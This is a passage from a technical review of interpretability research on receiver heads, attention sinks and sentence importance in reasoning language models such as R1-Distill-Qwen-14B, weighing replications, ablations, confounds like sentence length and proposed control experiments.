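If receiver heads help a model reason, training a model to reason might strengthen them. Bogdan and colleagues ran the base version of Qwen-14B, which had no such training, on the same 20 traces and identified its receiver heads the same way. The top 16 heads gave the highest-scoring sentences 1.8 times as much attention in the reasoning model as in the base model, and gave low-scoring sentences less. This comparison measures the amount of attention, which kurtosis does not.

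The same comparison with Llama-8B showed no difference, so the authors call their conclusion "somewhat tenuous." The base model was also processing text written by another model, in a style it would rarely produce itself, which could make its attention more diffuse. A further test could give both models ordinary text, such as textbook solutions. If the reasoning model's attention were more concentrated there too, unfamiliarity with the traces could not be the whole explanation.

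Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, provide more evidence that models do not need reasoning training to single out these sentences. They were looking for ways to edit a model's traces so that others cannot use them to train a copy, and tested whether a student model would attend to the same sentences as its teacher. The teacher was R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and the student was Llama-3.2-3B, an ordinary language model. They ran both models on the same 128 teacher traces and scored the sentences using each model's own receiver heads. They compared the two models' scores both before and after training the student on the teacher's traces.

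| Problems | Rank correlation before training | Rank correlation after training | Top-five overlap before training | Top-five overlap after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| MMLU | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

The last two columns give the Jaccard overlap. A value of 0.33 means that the models typically shared two or three of the five.

Most of the agreement between student and teacher was there before the student had seen any of the traces, though Hartman and colleagues emphasize the increase and conclude that the student inherits the teacher's broadcasting sentences. The models come from different developers and differ in size, so something about the text itself must lead both to rank the sentences in a similar order. Planning sentences may be useful to any model that predicts the rest of a trace. Both models may also be responding to position, length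 and punctuation, which were the same because they read the same text.

The team's method does not separate these possibilities. To choose the receiver heads, they first subtracted the average profile of all heads, which removes whatever attracts attention in general. But they scored the sentences using the receiver heads' raw attention, so the scores include that general pattern. Subtracting the average there too would show how much of the 0.70 is specific to receiver heads.

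### Replications in other models

The study by Hartman and colleagues is also the most thorough replication outside the original team. In a separate analysis of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, they selected receiver heads using ten traces per dataset and examined sentences in 50 others, so selection and testing used different data.

They measure how concentrated each head is with excess kurtosis, which subtracts 3 from kurtosis so that a bell curve scores zero. The median head had a value of 7.5, and the most concentrated 5 percent of heads had values above 23.2. A head would reach these two values if it split all its attention equally among about 8 and 4 percent of the sentences, respectively. The typical head is thus already rather concentrated, which suggests that receiver heads are one end of a continuous range rather than a separate kind. However, subtracting the average profile gives a head a large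 negative value at a sentence that it ignores but most heads attend to, and this raises its kurtosis as much as a large positive value would.

Their results on sentence types seem to contradict the original ones, but the two are compatible, and neither is much evidence for or against the other. Computation was the most common type among the ten highest-scoring sentences of each trace, but this is a count, and computation is also the most common type overall. In the original 20 traces, 32.7 percent of sentences are computation and only 15.5 percent are planning. With those proportions, a planning sentence could be twice as likely as a computation sentence to reach the top ten, and the top ten would still contain slightly more computation sentences. The team also assigned types by searching for keywords such as "alternatively" and "wait", and labeled every sentence without a keyword as computation.

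The other replications are much smaller. In *Understanding Reasoning with Thought Anchors and Probes*, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz describe a five-day student project in which R1-Distill-Llama-8B decided invented criminal cases. They found heads with high kurtosis and clear vertical stripes in their attention maps, and suggest that receiver heads are not specific to mathematics. They judged the similarity by eye and did not measure how consistent the heads were or which kinds of sentence the heads attended to.

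*Thought Anchors in Reasoning vs Non-Reasoning Models* (2026), a blog post, compares Qwen3-4B-Thinking with the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-4B-IT on 100 school mathematics problems. It defines receiver heads as the top 1 percent of each model's heads, which gives 12 of 1,152 in Qwen and 3 of 272 in Gemma. This cutoff fixes the share of receiver heads in each model, so the comparison can only show where they are. According to the post, Gemma's instruction training could account for some of the differences, and the two models' traces were not matched for length.

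Replications disagree about which layers contain the most concentrated heads:

| Model | Text | Where the most concentrated heads are | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Competition mathematics | More common in late layers | Bogdan and colleagues |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Competition mathematics | No trend toward late layers | Bogdan and colleagues |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Criminal cases | Mostly layers 19 to 31 | JeaniceK and colleagues |
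| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | School mathematics | Second half of the model | *Thought Anchors in Reasoning vs Non-Reasoning Models* |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | School mathematics | Early layers | *Thought Anchors in Reasoning vs Non-Reasoning Models* |

The two results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B are hard to reconcile. JeaniceK and colleagues describe their result as consistent with the original findings, but the late layers match only the Qwen result. Legal text might activate different heads. The two teams may also have measured different things, since a model can have a few very concentrated heads in its last layers without any upward trend across all its heads. Running the same code on both kinds of text, with the same number of heads, would show which explanation is right.

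It is also unclear how much models depend on these heads. In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, ablating receiver heads did significantly more damage than ablating other heads only when the ablation covered more than a quarter of all heads. *Exploration of Counterfactual Importance and Attention Heads*, a small follow-up, reports no significant effect in Qwen3-14B. These studies looked for receiver heads only in models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and most of the traces are about mathematics.

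## Attention sinks inside reasoning traces

A vertical stripe in the middle of a reasoning trace may be an attention sink, and the sentence at that position may contribute little or no information. Most known sinks form in the early layers, at the first token or at a few others that behave like it. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls these primary sinks and describes secondary sinks, which form in the middle layers, at any position in the text, and last for a limited number of layers. Models with secondary sinks include R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, in which Bogdan and colleagues discovered receiver heads.

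### Finding a secondary sink

Wong and colleagues had R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and two larger reasoning models solve competition mathematics problems, then looked for tokens that drew a lot of attention. In the residual stream, these tokens had vectors at least ten times as long as average, and the vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the first token's. This gave the team a faster test that doesn't use attention weights. Token t counts as a sink in layer ℓ if

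$$\frac{h_t^{\ell} \cdot h_0^{\ell}}{\|h_t^{\ell}\|\,\|h_0^{\ell}\|} > 0.95$$

where h is a token's residual-stream vector and token 0 is the first in the text. The left side is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

The test makes sense because the model rescales every vector before each attention layer. Two vectors that point in the same direction then produce nearly the same key and value, apart from the effect of position on the key. A head that attends to the first token should therefore also tend to attend to any token that passes the test.

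In one trace by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, tokens 0, 1 and 2 (the first token and two chat-format tokens) were primary sinks. Tokens 1120, 2768 and 9530 looked ordinary until layer 22. From then on, their residual-stream vectors were several orders of magnitude longer than those of normal tokens, and their keys and values were shorter, close to those of the first token.

Short value vectors suggest that heads add little when they attend to these tokens. They also make it less likely that the tokens carry the kind of tag that *Attention Sinks* attributes to sinks beyond the first token. But Wong and colleagues did not zero or swap the value vectors, and they leave open how secondary sinks affect the text a model writes.

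### How layer 22 creates them

The MLP in layer 22 turns these tokens into sinks. For 75 tokens that the team followed through the layer, the vectors entering the MLP had little similarity to the first token's, but the MLP's output pointed almost exactly in the first token's direction. The inputs from 250 sink tokens varied mainly along a few directions. When the team fed these main directions into the MLP one at a time, each produced an output in the same sink direction.

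Earlier layers largely determine which tokens will become sinks. By layer 19, the future sinks already formed a separate cluster from other tokens with little meaning. Replacing a future sink's vector in an earlier layer with an average token's often prevented the sink from forming, and replacements in later layers did so more often. It isn't clear why one comma or digit becomes a sink when hundreds of others don't.

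The length of the MLP's output vector predicts how strong the sink will be and how long it will last. Wong and colleagues measured strength by averaging the attention a token receives from all later positions, over all heads in a layer. A secondary sink's strength, relative to the first token's, rose in proportion to the logarithm of the output's length. Sinks lasted from 2 to 22 layers, so one that forms in layer 22 of this 48-layer model can last until about layer 44. The vertical attention score used to find receiver heads is an average similar to Wong and colleagues' strength measure, but for a sentence in a single head, so a strong sink can raise the score of the sentence that contains it.

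While a token acts as a sink, normalization should also hide its content, as it does at the first token. Heads in the first 22 layers can still use that content.

The first token attracts the least attention in the middle layers, where the secondary sinks appear. The team suggests that secondary sinks compensate for this decline, but the only evidence is that the two coincide. The replacement experiment could test this because it prevents secondary sinks from forming. If they do compensate, attention to the first token should rise when they are absent.

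### Which tokens and which models

Secondary sinks are mostly digits, whitespace and punctuation. In Qwen3-14B, newlines and spaces each made up about 20 percent of them, and the digits 0, 1, 2 and 9 made up another 32 percent. In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the digits 1 and 2 made up 23 percent. Wong and colleagues describe such tokens as semantically uninformative, although a digit in a calculation can determine the answer.

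The team gave traces written by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B to models from 11 families. They report secondary sinks in six families, all versions of Alibaba's Qwen: Qwen2, Qwen2-Math, Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math, Qwen3 and QwQ. Their counts also include secondary sinks in three of the four Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek R1. They found none in Llama 3.1, CodeLlama or Mathstral. Phi-4 had exactly one per trace on both sets of problems, which suggests that the sink is a fixed token in the prompt format rather than part of the reasoning.

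The table shows the average number of attention sinks per trace in models relevant to the receiver-head findings. The first set contains 30 traces on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. The second contains 500 traces that are probably shorter.

| Model | Secondary sinks per trace, AIME 2024 | Secondary sinks per trace, second set | Layer where most form (AIME 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
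| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 2.5 | 0.4 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (base model) | 2.9 | 0.5 | 22 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0 | 0 | None |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 43 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 2.7 | 1.3 | 16 |
| Qwen3-14B | 255 | 75 | 9 |

The counts include every token whose vector points in the sink direction, however little attention it attracts. Qwen3-32B had 1,124 such tokens per trace on the AIME problems. If they were all sinks in the same layer, they would average less than 0.1 percent of a head's attention each, because the head's attention weights sum to 1.

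Wong and colleagues suggest that secondary sinks support reasoning, because they become much more common after training on mathematical text. Qwen2-7B had 7 in the 30 AIME traces, while Qwen2-Math-7B had 68,709. But the two models use very different settings for their rotary position embeddings, and other researchers have linked these settings to extra sinks. That link is uncertain, since CodeLlama has the same setting as Qwen2-7B and no secondary sinks.

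Training a model to write long reasoning traces does not consistently increase the number of sinks. The count fell from 95,854 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 1,284 in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek built from it. Qwen2.5-32B had 72 sinks and QwQ-32B had 38. In Qwen3-8B, the count rose from 104 in the base model to 134 after later training. Individual sinks could still become stronger while their number falls.

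### Could secondary sinks produce receiver heads?

A receiver head concentrates its long-range attention on a few sentences, possibly because one of them contains a secondary sink. This explanation is an inference from two papers that studied the same model on different traces, and no published experiment appears to have tested it.

Secondary sinks and receiver heads appear in roughly the same layers. In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, secondary sinks exist only from layer 22 onward, and receiver heads are most common in late layers. Bogdan and colleagues' main example is a head in layer 36. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, secondary sinks form in layer 16 of 36, and *Thought Anchors in Reasoning vs Non-Reasoning Models* reports a sharp increase in kurtosis in the second half of the model. R1-Distill-Llama-8B has no detected secondary sinks, and Bogdan's team saw no such increase toward its late layers.

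Secondary sinks would also help explain why even randomly selected heads in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B tend to attend more to the same sentences. All the heads in a layer compute their keys from the same vectors, so one sink can draw attention from many of them.

However, if sinks that form in layer 22 were the main cause, kurtosis should jump at about that layer. Bogdan and colleagues instead describe kurtosis trending upward across the layers, and rising strongly in some late-layer heads. JeaniceK and colleagues found mostly late receiver heads in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, so secondary sinks can't be the only cause of late receiver heads.

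The Llama model is also the clearest evidence that receiver heads can exist without secondary sinks. Its receiver heads favored the same types of sentence as the Qwen model's, but less clearly, so secondary sinks might still exaggerate the pattern in Qwen.

R1-Distill-Qwen-14B also has too few secondary sinks to account for all the broadcasting sentences. It had 75 in the 30 AIME traces and 214 in the 500 others. At those rates, the 20 traces that Bogdan's team studied would contain about 9 to 50 in total. At least six sentences received high attention in the base-16 trace alone.

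A few sinks could still affect which heads count as receiver heads. The maximum kurtosis for a trace of average length is about 142. If a single sink gave a head that value in 40 percent of traces, and the head had an unremarkable value of 3 in the rest, its average would be close to 60, which could be enough to rank it high. But the highest-ranked head in Bogdan's study consistently focused on particular sentences across the 20 traces, which is harder to explain with so few sinks.

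The number of sinks also cannot explain why the reasoning model's receiver heads focused more strongly on their top sentences than the base model's did. The base model had more secondary sinks than the reasoning model, 87 compared with 75 on the AIME traces and 258 compared with 214 on the others. Stronger sinks in the reasoning model might still explain the difference.

In many cases, the sink tokens would also favor different sentences from the ones receiver heads favor. A sink on a digit should raise the scores of sentences that contain numbers. Most of those are computations, which receiver heads attend to least. Newline sinks could favor other types of sentence, depending on whether the software that splits the trace assigns a line break to the sentence before or after it.

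The sink explanation is more plausible for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model that Hartman and colleagues analyzed. They listed the ten highest-scoring sentences in each trace, and the 12 to 43 secondary sinks per trace could account for all ten. Computation was the most common sentence type on their lists, as we would expect from sinks on digits, but it is also the most common type in traces generally. However, Llama-3.2-3B ranked the sentences in much the same order even before training on the traces. Wong and colleagues did not test that model, but they found no secondary sinks in the Llama models they did test. If Llama-3.2-3B has none either, most of the agreement must have another cause.

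Qwen3-14B has even more secondary sinks. *Exploration of Counterfactual Importance and Attention Heads* reports that ablating the model's receiver heads had no significant effect. If those heads mostly attended to secondary sinks, that would explain the result, though the paper mentions it only in a single remark about a small experiment posted on a forum.

### Why short sentences score higher

The vertical attention score averages over tokens, so sentence length could produce some of the same patterns even in a model without secondary sinks.

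Suppose a head gives 5 percent of its attention to one token and spreads the other 95 percent evenly over 2,000 tokens. An ordinary sentence then averages about 0.05 percent per token. A 5-token sentence containing the heavily attended token scores about 22 times as much, but a 40-token sentence containing it scores less than 4 times as much. The short sentence would therefore look like a broadcasting sentence, while the long one would not stand out much.

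Short sentences would have more extreme scores even without a sink. An average over 5 tokens varies more than an average over 40, about 2.8 times as much if the tokens' weights are independent. The highest scores in a trace therefore tend to belong to short sentences, and kurtosis depends mostly on the highest scores. The measure that Zhang and colleagues used to find Reasoning-Focus Heads has the opposite bias because it sums attention instead of averaging it.

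Sentence types probably also differ in length. Qwen's tokenizer gives each digit its own token, so the computation "393216+24576=417,792" in the base-16 trace takes 20 tokens, while the planning sentence "Let me compute each term:" takes six. One heavily attended token would raise the planning sentence's score more than three times as much as the computation's. This could contribute to the low scores of computation sentences in both Qwen and Llama.

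The base-16 trace suggests that length is only part of the explanation. Of the six sentences that Bogdan and colleagues list as receiving high attention, three are short (five, seven and three words), two have 19 words each, and the sixth, one of the longest in the trace, has about 30 words and a formula. For a single token to give that long sentence the same score as "That seems correct.", it would need roughly ten times as much attention as a single token in the short sentence. The long sentence's high score therefore probably comes from several tokens or from one that attracts a great deal of attention. Some very short sentences, such as "Hmm, let's see." and "There's a discrepancy here.", are not among the six, though the list gives only examples.

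### A check that would separate the explanations

Bogdan's team checked informally whether position affected their findings, but they did not remove sinks or control for sentence length. No later study appears to have recomputed the scores with those controls. The model is open and the original analysis used only 20 traces, so the computation would be small:

1. Find the sink tokens in each layer with the cosine test, and leave them out of the sentence averages in the layers where they are sinks.
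2. Multiply each remaining attention weight by the length of the value vector after the output matrix, so that tokens count for roughly what they contribute.
3. Compare sentences of similar length, or estimate the effect of length and subtract it.
4. Recompute every head's kurtosis, rank the heads again, and compare the sentence types.

The experimenter should apply these controls separately before combining them. If the top heads lose their high kurtosis in step 1, sinks caused much of their apparent focus. If they lose it only in step 3, the cause was sentence length. If the same heads still rank highest and favor planning sentences after all the corrections, neither sinks nor sentence length is enough to explain the result. R1-Distill-Llama-8B would be a useful comparison, because removing secondary sinks should change nothing there.

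The 0.95 threshold in step 1 might exclude weaker sinks, such as a token with a similarity of 0.90, from the published counts for both Llama and Qwen. Repeating the analysis at several lower thresholds would show whether such tokens matter. A token could also attract attention for little reason without pointing in the first token's direction, and the cosine test would miss it at any threshold. Step 2 would still reduce that token's influence if its value vector is short.

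Attention alone is a poor way to identify the sinks. Oskin excluded any token with more than 5 percent of a passage's attention. That rule suits a study of what heads do with the rest, but in a study of the sinks themselves it could remove the tokens being studied, including any that supply useful information. The cosine test avoids this circularity because it doesn't use attention weights.

*Thought Anchors in Reasoning vs Non-Reasoning Models* warns that kurtosis depends on how the software splits the trace and on the number of sentences, so sentence boundaries need a separate control. The experimenter could keep the attention weights fixed and shuffle the sentence lengths, which moves the boundaries to arbitrary places. If a head's kurtosis stayed just as high, its attention would be concentrated on individual tokens or stretches of text rather than on sentences as units.

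A stripe that passes all these tests could still deliver the same vector regardless of the sentence's content, like the broadcast sinks that Fesser and colleagues found in image models. The experimenter would therefore also have to swap value vectors between traces.

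## Whether heavy attention identifies the sentences that matter

Researchers argued about whether attention explains a model's output years before reasoning models existed. The argument began with recurrent networks, an older type of language model that often had a single attention layer just before the output. That layer gave each input word one weight, and many papers presented the highest-weighted words as the reasons for a prediction.

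### The 2019 debate

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. They reasoned that if the weights do, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and moving attention to other words should change the prediction. Neither held consistently. On film reviews, the rank correlation between a word's weight and the effect of deleting it was only about 0.3. In one negative review, the model attended heavily to "waste", but a different set of weights, concentrated on "was", gave the same prediction.

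Part of the reason is probably that a recurrent network mixes information between words before the attention layer, so the vector at "was" can also contain information about "waste". In simpler networks without this mixing, attention agreed better with a gradient-based measure, at 0.65 on film reviews compared with 0.37 for the recurrent network. A reasoning model mixes information in every layer, so a head in a late layer that attends to one sentence may pick up information from earlier sentences.

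Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but not the argument from alternative weights. A trained model computes its weights from the text, but Jain and Wallace had shuffled the weights at random or searched, one example at a time, for very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. An average film review has 179 tokens, which gives 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve. It is therefore unsurprising that other solutions exist, and they don't show that the model's own weights explain nothing.

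Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the models needed attention. Giving every word the same weight barely changed performance on news articles, where the score went from 0.964 to 0.960, so those articles could not be used to settle the dispute. They then passed the attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and only 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend elsewhere while making similar predictions. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter, although they were a poor measure of each word's importance.

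### Four premises

Neither paper studied models like R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, in which most heads are many layers away from the output. But the same gap between attention and importance appears in the argument that receiver heads identify the important sentences of a trace. That argument needs four premises:

1. The heads concentrate reliably on particular sentences.
2. What they fetch from those sentences is content.
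3. The content changes the text that the model writes later.
4. The change matters to the final answer.

Receiver heads concentrate their attention on particular sentences fairly consistently, although position and sentence length affect the scores. It is still unclear whether the heads fetch content from those sentences, because attention sinks can also produce vertical stripes in attention maps. Even if they do, the content may not affect the answer. A head can copy information to a position where no later component uses it, and a sentence can change the wording of many later sentences without changing the answer.

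Hartman and colleagues already rely on attention to choose which sentences of a trace to edit. They score each sentence by the attention it receives through receiver heads, and they write that this score "identifies which sentences are influential". They expect edits to planning and self-reflective sentences to disrupt the reasoning that another model could learn from, while leaving most calculations and the final answer intact.

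### Measuring the effect on the answer

Counterfactual importance is the shift in the final answers, over 100 continuations, when a sentence of different meaning takes the original's place. To judge meaning, Bogdan and colleagues use a separate model that turns both sentences into vectors, which count as different if their cosine similarity is below 0.8. They measure the shift with the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

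$$\mathrm{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

Here S is the original sentence, T is its replacement, and A and A′ are the final answers with and without the original. Suppose the model answers 19 in 60 percent of the continuations that keep S and 20 in the other 40 percent. When T replaces S, it answers 19 in 20 percent and 20 in 80 percent. The importance of S is then 0.2 ln(0.2/0.6) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.4), or about 0.33.

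The base-16 trace shows why the filter for meaning is necessary. Sentence 13 proposes converting the number to decimal, and one of its replacements was "Let me try converting the number to decimal first". This replacement proposes the same plan, so counting it would make sentence 13 look less important than it is.

An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately. Computations matter most by that measure. But a model that has just chosen the right plan can't answer yet, so forced answering misses the importance of sentence 13, after which the continuations became much more accurate. Counterfactual importance is highest for planning and for expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking. Computations score lower on counterfactual importance because the model tends to produce them anyway once it has a plan.

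The method works poorly for overdetermined sentences, which the preceding text almost forces the model to write. After "Now, adding all these up:", most continuations will contain the same sum. If only 8 of the 100 replacements differ in meaning, the estimated share of correct answers has a standard error of up to 18 percentage points. Random variation also raises the KL divergence, so a sentence with no effect would get an average importance of about 0.07 with 8 different replacements, compared with about 0.015 with 50. Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates from fewer than about ten different replacements are unreliable.

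A sentence with low counterfactual importance may still have contributed to the answer, because an answer can be overdetermined. The model calculates 419,430 twice in the base-16 trace, so replacing either calculation might leave the answer unchanged even though the answer depends on at least one of them. The model can also correct an omission later in the trace.

Counterfactual importance, which measures a sentence's effect on the final answer, is compared with attention from receiver heads only by sentence type. Planning and uncertainty sentences rank high on both measures, and computation sentences rank low on both. But for self-checking sentences at least, heavy attention is a poor guide to what determines the answer. They are among the three types that receive the most attention, yet their counterfactual importance is low. They tend to come in the second half of a trace, when there is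 often less left to decide.

### Measuring the effect on later text

Attention suppression leaves the finished trace as it is and blocks all attention to one sentence, i. For each token t of a later sentence j, Bogdan's team compare the model's predictions with the block, p̃, to its normal predictions, p:

$$\mathrm{effect}(i \to j) = \frac{1}{|S_j|}\sum_{t \in S_j} \log D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\tilde{p}_t \,\|\, p_t\big]$$

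Suppression is better suited than resampling to finding direct links between two sentences, because the text in between can't change. But it doesn't isolate those links completely, because it also changes the internal vectors of the sentences in between, and later tokens can attend to those.

Blocking attention to a sentence also puts the model in a state unlike any in training. If the sentence contains an attention sink, the predictions may shift even when its content is irrelevant. The team therefore checked the suppression results against resampling.

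Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, raise a different objection. The KL divergence measures how much the predictions change at a position, but not whether the sentence that the model actually wrote there became less likely. Suppose the trace contains "19" at some point, and blocking attention to sentence A or sentence B changes the predictions there as follows:

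| Next token | Normal probability | Sentence A blocked | Sentence B blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| 18 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| KL divergence from normal | | 0.18 | 0.16 |

By this measure, sentence A has the larger effect. But blocking A only swaps the probabilities of two tokens the model didn't write, while blocking sentence B lowers the probability of the token the model wrote.

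Wei and colleagues' own method, AttriCoT, removes one part of the text at a time and measures the change in the log-probability of each later part as written. A linear model then estimates how much each earlier part influences each later one. To compare methods, they removed the parts each method ranked highest and measured how far the log-probability fell. On school mathematics problems with R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, AttriCoT scored 217 and the better version of the KL measure scored 182. A method that needs less computation because it blocks attention in only one layer scored at most 111.

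This comparison favors AttriCoT, because the log-probability after removal is the quantity that AttriCoT estimates. The comparison also uses a version of the KL measure that deletes sentences instead of blocking attention to them, so the results don't show how well attention suppression would do. The low score of the one-layer method isn't evidence against receiver heads either, since that method blocks attention in all the heads of a layer and doesn't use their attention weights to measure importance.

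Wei and colleagues also criticize the KL method for leaving out only one sentence at a time. If a trace states a fact twice, removing just one of the statements may change nothing. But AttriCoT also removes one part at a time by default, and a version that removes pairs as well scored only slightly higher, at 219. A linear model without interaction terms can't represent cases where either of two statements is enough, so removing pairs may not solve the problem.

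### What a correlation of 0.2 allows

Bogdan and colleagues also tested whether the sentences that receive the most attention have the largest effects on later text. For resampling, they measured how much more often a sentence similar to a given later one appears when the model keeps the original sentence than when it generates a replacement. In a trace about page numbers, for example, a plan to count the 4's in the units place made a sentence like "Starting with the 4's." 39 percentage points more likely. For each sentence, they averaged the size of these effects over all sentences more than four positions later, and they did the same for suppression. They then compared both averages with the attention each sentence received through the top 64 receiver heads.

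| Measures compared | Mean rank correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling effect | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Receiver-head attention and suppression effect | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| Suppression and resampling, for pairs of sentences | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Suppression and resampling, for pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |

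The correlation of 0.22 was consistent, with positive values in 18 of the 20 traces. But it concerns the effect on later sentences rather than the final answer, so it supports the third premise and not the fourth.

The correlation is also too weak to be much use for judging a single sentence. If the two measures are jointly normal, the sentence with more attention would have the larger effect in about 57 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. A sentence in the top tenth for attention would have about an 18 percent chance of being in the top tenth for effect, instead of 10 percent. In a trace of 144 sentences, two or three of the 14 most attended would be among the 14 most influential. The relationship could be stronger among the highest scores, which an average correlation would not reveal.

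Resampling is noisy, so the true correlation may be higher. If half of the variation in the measured effects were noise, the correlation with the true effects would be about 0.31. The sentence with more attention would then have the larger effect in about 60 percent of pairs of sentences.

Sentence position could also produce some of the correlation, because the proximity effect that raises the attention scores of late sentences should raise their average influence too. Wei and colleagues found that, on most sets of problems, the average influence of a step in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B rose steeply at the end of the trace, and they attribute the rise to the averaging. Dilution lowers the attention scores of late sentences, so the net effect on the correlation is unclear. Recomputing the correlation for sentences at similar positions would show how much of it is due to position.

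Some of the 0.19 correlation with suppression likely comes from how suppression works, because blocking a sentence that receives a lot of attention disturbs the heads more than blocking one that receives little, whatever the sentences contain. Resampling doesn't manipulate the attention weights, so its 0.22 correlation is better evidence.

The two causal measures agree no better than this, with a correlation of 0.20. Bogdan's team regard that as substantial, since the measures capture partly different effects and resampling is noisy. But with a correlation of this size, suppression can't confirm which particular sentences are influential. The upper two correlations in the table are for single sentences and the lower two are for pairs of sentences, so the two sets are not directly comparable.

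### Switching off receiver heads

If the model depends on what receiver heads fetch, removing those heads should lower its accuracy. Bogdan and colleagues tested this on 32 mathematics problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved between 10 and 90 percent of the time, with 16 attempts at each. They ablated the heads with the highest kurtosis and, for comparison, the same number of other heads from each layer. Without ablation, the model was right 64.1 percent of the time.

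| Heads ablated | Share of all heads | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| 256 | 13% | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27% | 27.7% | 37.3% |

The difference at 512 heads is significant (p = 0.02), and it remains when the team leaves out attempts that ran out of space before reaching an answer. The control heads are matched by layer, which makes the control stronger than in many ablation studies. Ablating them still caused a 26.8-point drop, nearly three quarters of the 36.4-point drop from ablating the receiver heads, so most of the damage evidently comes from removing so many heads, regardless of which ones. The team tested three different head counts, and a standard correction for three tests would raise the p-value to about 0.06.

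In some late layers, more than half of the heads were among the top 512, so there weren't enough others for a separate control group. In those layers, the team used the heads with the lowest kurtosis as controls, so some heads were in both groups. This overlap may have made the difference look smaller than it is.

These results are weak evidence about the heads that identify broadcasting sentences. Most analyses of those sentences used the top 16 heads, while the largest ablation removed 512. Removing even the top 128 had no significant effect. A head ranked 500th may not concentrate on a few sentences much more than an ordinary head.

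Bogdan's team suggest that the model may compensate for missing heads. Some traces run to more than 10,000 tokens, so the model has many chances to notice and correct an error. Other heads may also take over immediately, as backup heads do in smaller models. Both explanations are plausible, but they make the hypothesis harder to test, because a small effect could mean either that the heads are unimportant or that the model compensated for losing them. But long traces also give a damaged model more chances to go wrong. Masking about 5 percent of heads ruined performance on the needle test when those heads were retrieval heads, so compensation has limits, at least for copying.

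A small follow-up on the forum LessWrong used one problem and 12 continuations to compare the counterfactual importance of individual sentences before and after ablating receiver heads in the distilled Qwen and Llama models. Planning sentences became about twice as important, and computations became less important. If receiver heads carried the influence of planning sentences, removing them should have made those sentences less important. But 12 continuations are too few to draw a conclusion from, because an accuracy of 50 percent estimated from them has a standard error of 14 points.

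Ablating a head removes its attention to every sentence, so it can't show whether a particular sentence matters. A more specific test would block only the heads' attention to one broadcasting sentence and let the model continue from there. Its final answers would then be compared with those it gives when the same heads' attention to another sentence, of similar length and position, is blocked. Researchers have done something similar with retrieval heads by blocking their attention to the needle. In a reasoning trace, this would test the third and fourth premises together. Blocking attention only while the model writes the next few sentences, and measuring the change in those sentences, would give the model less opportunity to compensate.

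### Legal reasoning

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics. JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz repeated the resampling on 18 of their invented criminal cases where the verdict varied between attempts, using 100 continuations by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The sentences that most affected the verdict mainly recalled facts of the case rather than expressing plans or doubts. The team suggests that legal reasoning depends more on weighing many facts than on choosing a method. Sentences that recall facts are also common in legal traces, which may explain some of this result.

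If receiver heads also favor planning sentences in legal traces, heavy attention would identify the wrong sentences there. JeaniceK and colleagues found receiver heads in R1-Distill-Llama-8B on these cases but didn't report which types of sentence the heads favored.

They did compare importance with ordinary attention, averaged over the whole trace. The correlation was 0.23, but most of the important sentences received less attention than average because attention went mainly to recent text. The sentence that gave the verdict didn't clearly attend to the important sentences either, except in a few hand-picked examples. The correlation doesn't replicate the 0.22 from mathematics, despite the similar value, because it was calculated from attention in general rather than receiver heads, and from effects on the verdict rather than on later sentences.

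The team also deleted sentences and measured the effect on later ones. Most sentences depended mainly on the one just before them. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern, with influence falling quickly over the first few steps and then leveling off. Receiver-head scores leave out nearby sentences, where most of the influence occurs.

Some links were longer. In a drug case, deleting sentence 3 affected sentence 19. But both sentences contain "The prosecution says" and "the threshold", and the team suspects that induction heads may explain this link and several others. Deleting a fact from the indictment mainly affected the sentences that restated it. To find out whether the model also used the fact in an inference, an experimenter would have to delete the restatements as well.

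JeaniceK and colleagues saw little overlap between the sentences that different methods ranked highest, and they contrast this with the original study, whose correlations they describe as high. Those correlations were only about 0.2, which would also look like little overlap to someone comparing a few traces by eye. JeaniceK's team also used different models for different methods, so the two studies may not disagree.

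### Shuffling and deleting steps

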